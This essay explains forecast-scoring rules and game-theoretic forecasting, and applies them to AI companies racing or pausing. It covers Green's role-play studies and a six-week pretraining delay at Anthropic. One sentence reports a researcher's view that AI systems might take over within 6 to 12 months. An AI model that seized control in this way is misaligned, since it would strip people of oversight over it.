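Forecasters commonly use two rules to score a probability once they know the outcome. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. The invented forecast of 77 percent would get a Brier score of about 0.053 if the event happened and 0.593 if it didn't, and a logarithmic score of about 0.261 if it happened and 1.470 if it didn't.

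| | The company races | The company doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.053 | 0.593 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.26 | 1.47 |

Both rules give a forecaster a reason to report what she believes. Suppose she thinks the probability is q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her report p affects only the squared gap between p and q, which is smallest when she reports q. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat certainty. Someone who assigns an event zero probability gets a Brier score of 1 if it happens, and an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

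If the analyst is right about all three games, her expected Brier score is 0.177. Learning which game the company is in would lower it by only 0.024 on average. Learning which equilibrium the companies are in, if the game has two, would lower it by another 0.105. The remaining 0.048 comes from mixing, and research into payoffs or intentions could not remove it if the company really chooses at random.

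A single event can't show whether it does. Suppose the company is in the mixed game, draws lots with a 60 percent chance of racing, and ends up racing. A forecaster who wrongly believed that racing was the best choice whatever the rival did, and so said 100 percent, gets a perfect score of 0. The analyst who said 77 gets 0.053, and a forecaster who knew the company's exact odds and said 60 comes last with 0.16. Scores over many events would be fairer. But to distinguish a company that races 60 percent of the time from one that races half the time, a standard test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs nearly 200 independent decisions. No AI company will make 200 comparable decisions about its largest models while its payoffs stay the same.

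A second decision by the same company would tell us more about where the uncertainty came from. If the 77 percent came entirely from a lottery, the forecast for the next decision would still be 77 percent, whatever the company did first. But in the invented example, a company that has raced once is probably in a game or an equilibrium where it will race again, so the forecast rises to 94 percent. If it paced the first time, the game can't be one where racing is its best choice whatever the rival does, and the forecast falls to 21 percent. These forecasts assume that the game and the equilibrium stay the same between decisions.

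In 2007 the economists Erev, Roth and colleagues suggested judging such theories by how well they approximate behaviour on average across many randomly chosen games. Ordinary experiments are good at showing that a theory is false, but with enough data one can reject any theory of behaviour. To measure how good an approximation equilibrium gives, they calculated how many pairs of players a researcher would have to watch before those pairs' average behaviour predicted the next pair better than the theory did. This standard is lenient for forecasts about AI companies, since a forecaster has almost no earlier pairs to watch.

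### Game theorists, students and actors

Game theorists had done little to test whether their training helps them predict real conflicts when Kesten Green published *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He wrote descriptions of real conflicts or took them from earlier work, disguising some of them. He then gave people a list of possible decisions for each conflict and asked which one the parties actually made. Some people, mostly students, used their own judgement. Others, also mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups until they reached a decision, which Green took as their forecast. He also emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 sent usable forecasts. The table gives the share of correct forecasts.

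| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Managers argue over a steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company and a disputed product, Panalba | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
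| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Game theorists predicted better than people with no special training, but role-players did far better than either. The game theorists' advantage over untrained people came from the Panalba case, in which a drug company's board made a decision without interacting with its opponents. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded the case for that reason. Without it, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, no better than chance, while role-players were right 61 percent of the time. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since much of the data came from his own earlier experiments and he had arranged for the journal to accept the paper as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers.

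It is unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Green asked them how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The average rating was 2.6 for knowledge of game theory and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts with higher ratings for knowledge were right 48 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the rest, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance. The game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, including reading, and those who spent longer or had more experience did no better. Six of the game theorists who declined to take part said it was inappropriate to apply game theory to the problems. They may have been right, but that would weaken the case for using it to make forecasts.

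Commentators also criticized the choice of conflicts. Erev, Roth and their co-authors suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others, as did Goodwin. Gary Bolton argued that designing a good role-play itself requires some game theory. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of the comments threatened his conclusion. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study, including a takeover battle and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Game theorists got 75 percent of forecasts right on the water dispute and none right on the takeover. Across eight conflicts, excluding Panalba, game theorists averaged 31 percent, the same as untrained judges, while role-players averaged 62 percent. Before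 seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had expected game theorists to get about 50 percent right and role-players about 40 percent.

Role-players were more accurate in all eight conflicts, which is unlikely to be luck. The exact percentages are much less certain, because a hundred forecasts still cover only eight events. For example, 60 percent of role-players predicted the football players' long strike. If such negotiations lead to a long strike three times in five, the role-players may have got the odds right, and even the best possible forecaster would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

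Green's measure also doesn't account for probabilities, since a forecaster had to name one decision to be right. He told the game theorists that they could give probabilities instead, and only one did. That forecaster gave a probability of zero to the artists' victory, which is what actually happened, so the forecast would get the worst possible score under the logarithmic rule. The study is good evidence against trusting a game theorist's quick opinion, but it provides little evidence about equilibrium probabilities, because nobody calculated any.

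Role-play can produce probabilities, though, because different groups reach different decisions. In Armstrong's example of contract negotiations between a forecasting institute and its publisher, unaided judges put the chance of cancellation at 12 percent. Role-playing groups ended in cancellation 42 percent of the time, as did the real negotiations. The Brier scores are 0.77 for the judges and 0.34 for the role-players. This is one event, so it proves little, but the 42 percent was a useful warning of an outcome that was not the most likely one under either method.

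### How people state AI forecasts now

Few forecasts about AI look like the one in the invented example. They usually take one of three forms.

A scenario is a connected story about what rivals might do. The AI Futures Project published one called *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read. Its successor, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, is closer to a policy proposal. It recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong in some detail, so there is no sensible way to score it as a whole. It can still show how one side's move gives the other a reason to respond, and the reader can judge each step. In this respect a scenario resembles Green's role-plays, except that the same people write all the parts.

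Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several dated forecasts about AI in November, after a report by the evaluation group METR led many people to revise their expectations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Forecasters often give a median date, which implies a 50 percent chance that the event will happen by then. A 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the forecaster has to give probabilities for several dates before anyone can tell a good forecast from a poor one. Christiano's warning is also hard to score because he wants people to act on it in a way that would make it false.

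A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if someone acts in a certain way. In his essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already available, which is only slightly behind. Conditional forecasts of this kind are the easiest to combine with game theory, because the analyst can leave the choice open and estimate separately how likely each choice is. They are difficult to score because we can't observe what happens both with and without the waiting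 period.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted more time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

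The next day, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. This is much less than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's separate 14-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

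Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. By delaying, Anthropic may lose six weeks to its rivals, while everyone gains 2 to 3 days. A game theorist would need the loss to work out whether Anthropic has a reason to delay, and the gain to work out whether the delay matters.

Suppose an analyst had applied the invented forecast to Anthropic in October. She would have given a 77 percent chance of starting on time and scored 0.593, worse than an uninformed guess of 50 percent. That wouldn't show that her forecast was bad, since a 77 percent forecast should fail nearly one time in four. It would be more useful to check which source of uncertainty produced the surprise.

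Mixing probably doesn't explain the delay, because Amodei announced it and gave reasons for it, while a company in a mixed equilibrium has a reason to hide its choice until it makes it. Private information and payoffs probably mattered more. Only Anthropic knew how good its security was. As for the payoffs, RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, suggested that Amodei might see perhaps an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly, and 60 percent if someone else does. Stopping alone would then be worse than moving quickly. If we add an invented figure of 95 percent for a world in which everyone slows down, and r is the probability that the others follow, stopping gives 95r + 60(1 − r), which is more than 80 when r is above 57 percent. Near that threshold, a small change in Anthropic's trust in its rivals could reverse its choice.

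It is harder to tell from one delay which equilibrium the companies are in. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, a company that has fallen behind races at full speed while the leader waits. So if Anthropic paused while its rivals carried on, it could be pacing or making a unilateral sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the racing equilibrium survives even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can, so an analyst couldn't identify the equilibrium from good news about safety.

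It is also unclear what happened. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside would probably reveal it. Outsiders can't see the original schedule, so the question "Will Anthropic delay its next training run?" would be hard to settle without taking Anthropic's word for it. The game-theoretic categories are also vague, since Anthropic slowed its pretraining but continued its research, which is neither racing nor pausing.

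The delay may matter mainly through how rivals respond to it. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would produce a two-month postponement. If Anthropic's example made the whole industry 5 percentage points more likely to adopt such a period, the expected gain would be roughly three days, about as much as the delay achieves directly. A technical model can't estimate that increase, because it depends on how companies expect each other to act. That is a question for game theory, which has so far answered it with lists of possible equilibria.

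### What the equilibrium adds, and what it costs

Equilibrium probabilities are most useful when there is no record to learn from. No record exists of how often states have cheated on inspections of AI training, and an analyst who relied on the cheating rate under some other treaty would ignore that states choose strategically whether to cheat. She can get a first estimate from the inspection game. To do this she has to write down the payoffs, so someone who disagrees can point to the one that looks wrong. Critics have much less to work with when an expert gives only a number.

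The equilibrium probability is only as reliable as those payoffs. In the inspection game, the state's 5 percent chance of violating was the cost of a visit, 1, divided by the harm of an unseen violation, 20. Suppose both players know the harm, but the analyst knows only that it is equally likely to be 5 or 50. The state violates 20 percent of the time if the harm is 5 and 2 percent if it is 50, so she should forecast 11 percent. If she instead solves the game once using the average harm of 27.5, she gets 3.6 percent, about a third of the right answer. She has to solve the game for each set of payoffs and average the results, as Wolpert recommends.

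An averaged forecast also loses the consistency of an equilibrium forecast. In the invented example's mixed game, the rival is indifferent only if he expects 60 percent, so believing the published 77 percent would end his indifference. This may not matter much in practice. The rival knows his own payoffs and probably has a good idea of which game he is in, so he has little reason to adopt the estimate of an analyst who knows less.

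An analyst who uses equilibria also has to guard against their certainty. If racing is a company's best choice whatever its rival does, the equilibrium probability of pacing is exactly zero, but companies sometimes act against the interests a model assigns them. If she relied on that game alone and the company paced, her logarithmic score would be infinite. She could allow for mistakes and motives outside the model by setting the probability of racing in that game at 97 percent instead of 100, which would lower the invented forecast from 77 to about 76 percent. Harsanyi's private reasons and the noise in quantal response equilibrium have a similar effect, but she would still have to choose their size, with little data on decisions as rare as starting a major training run.
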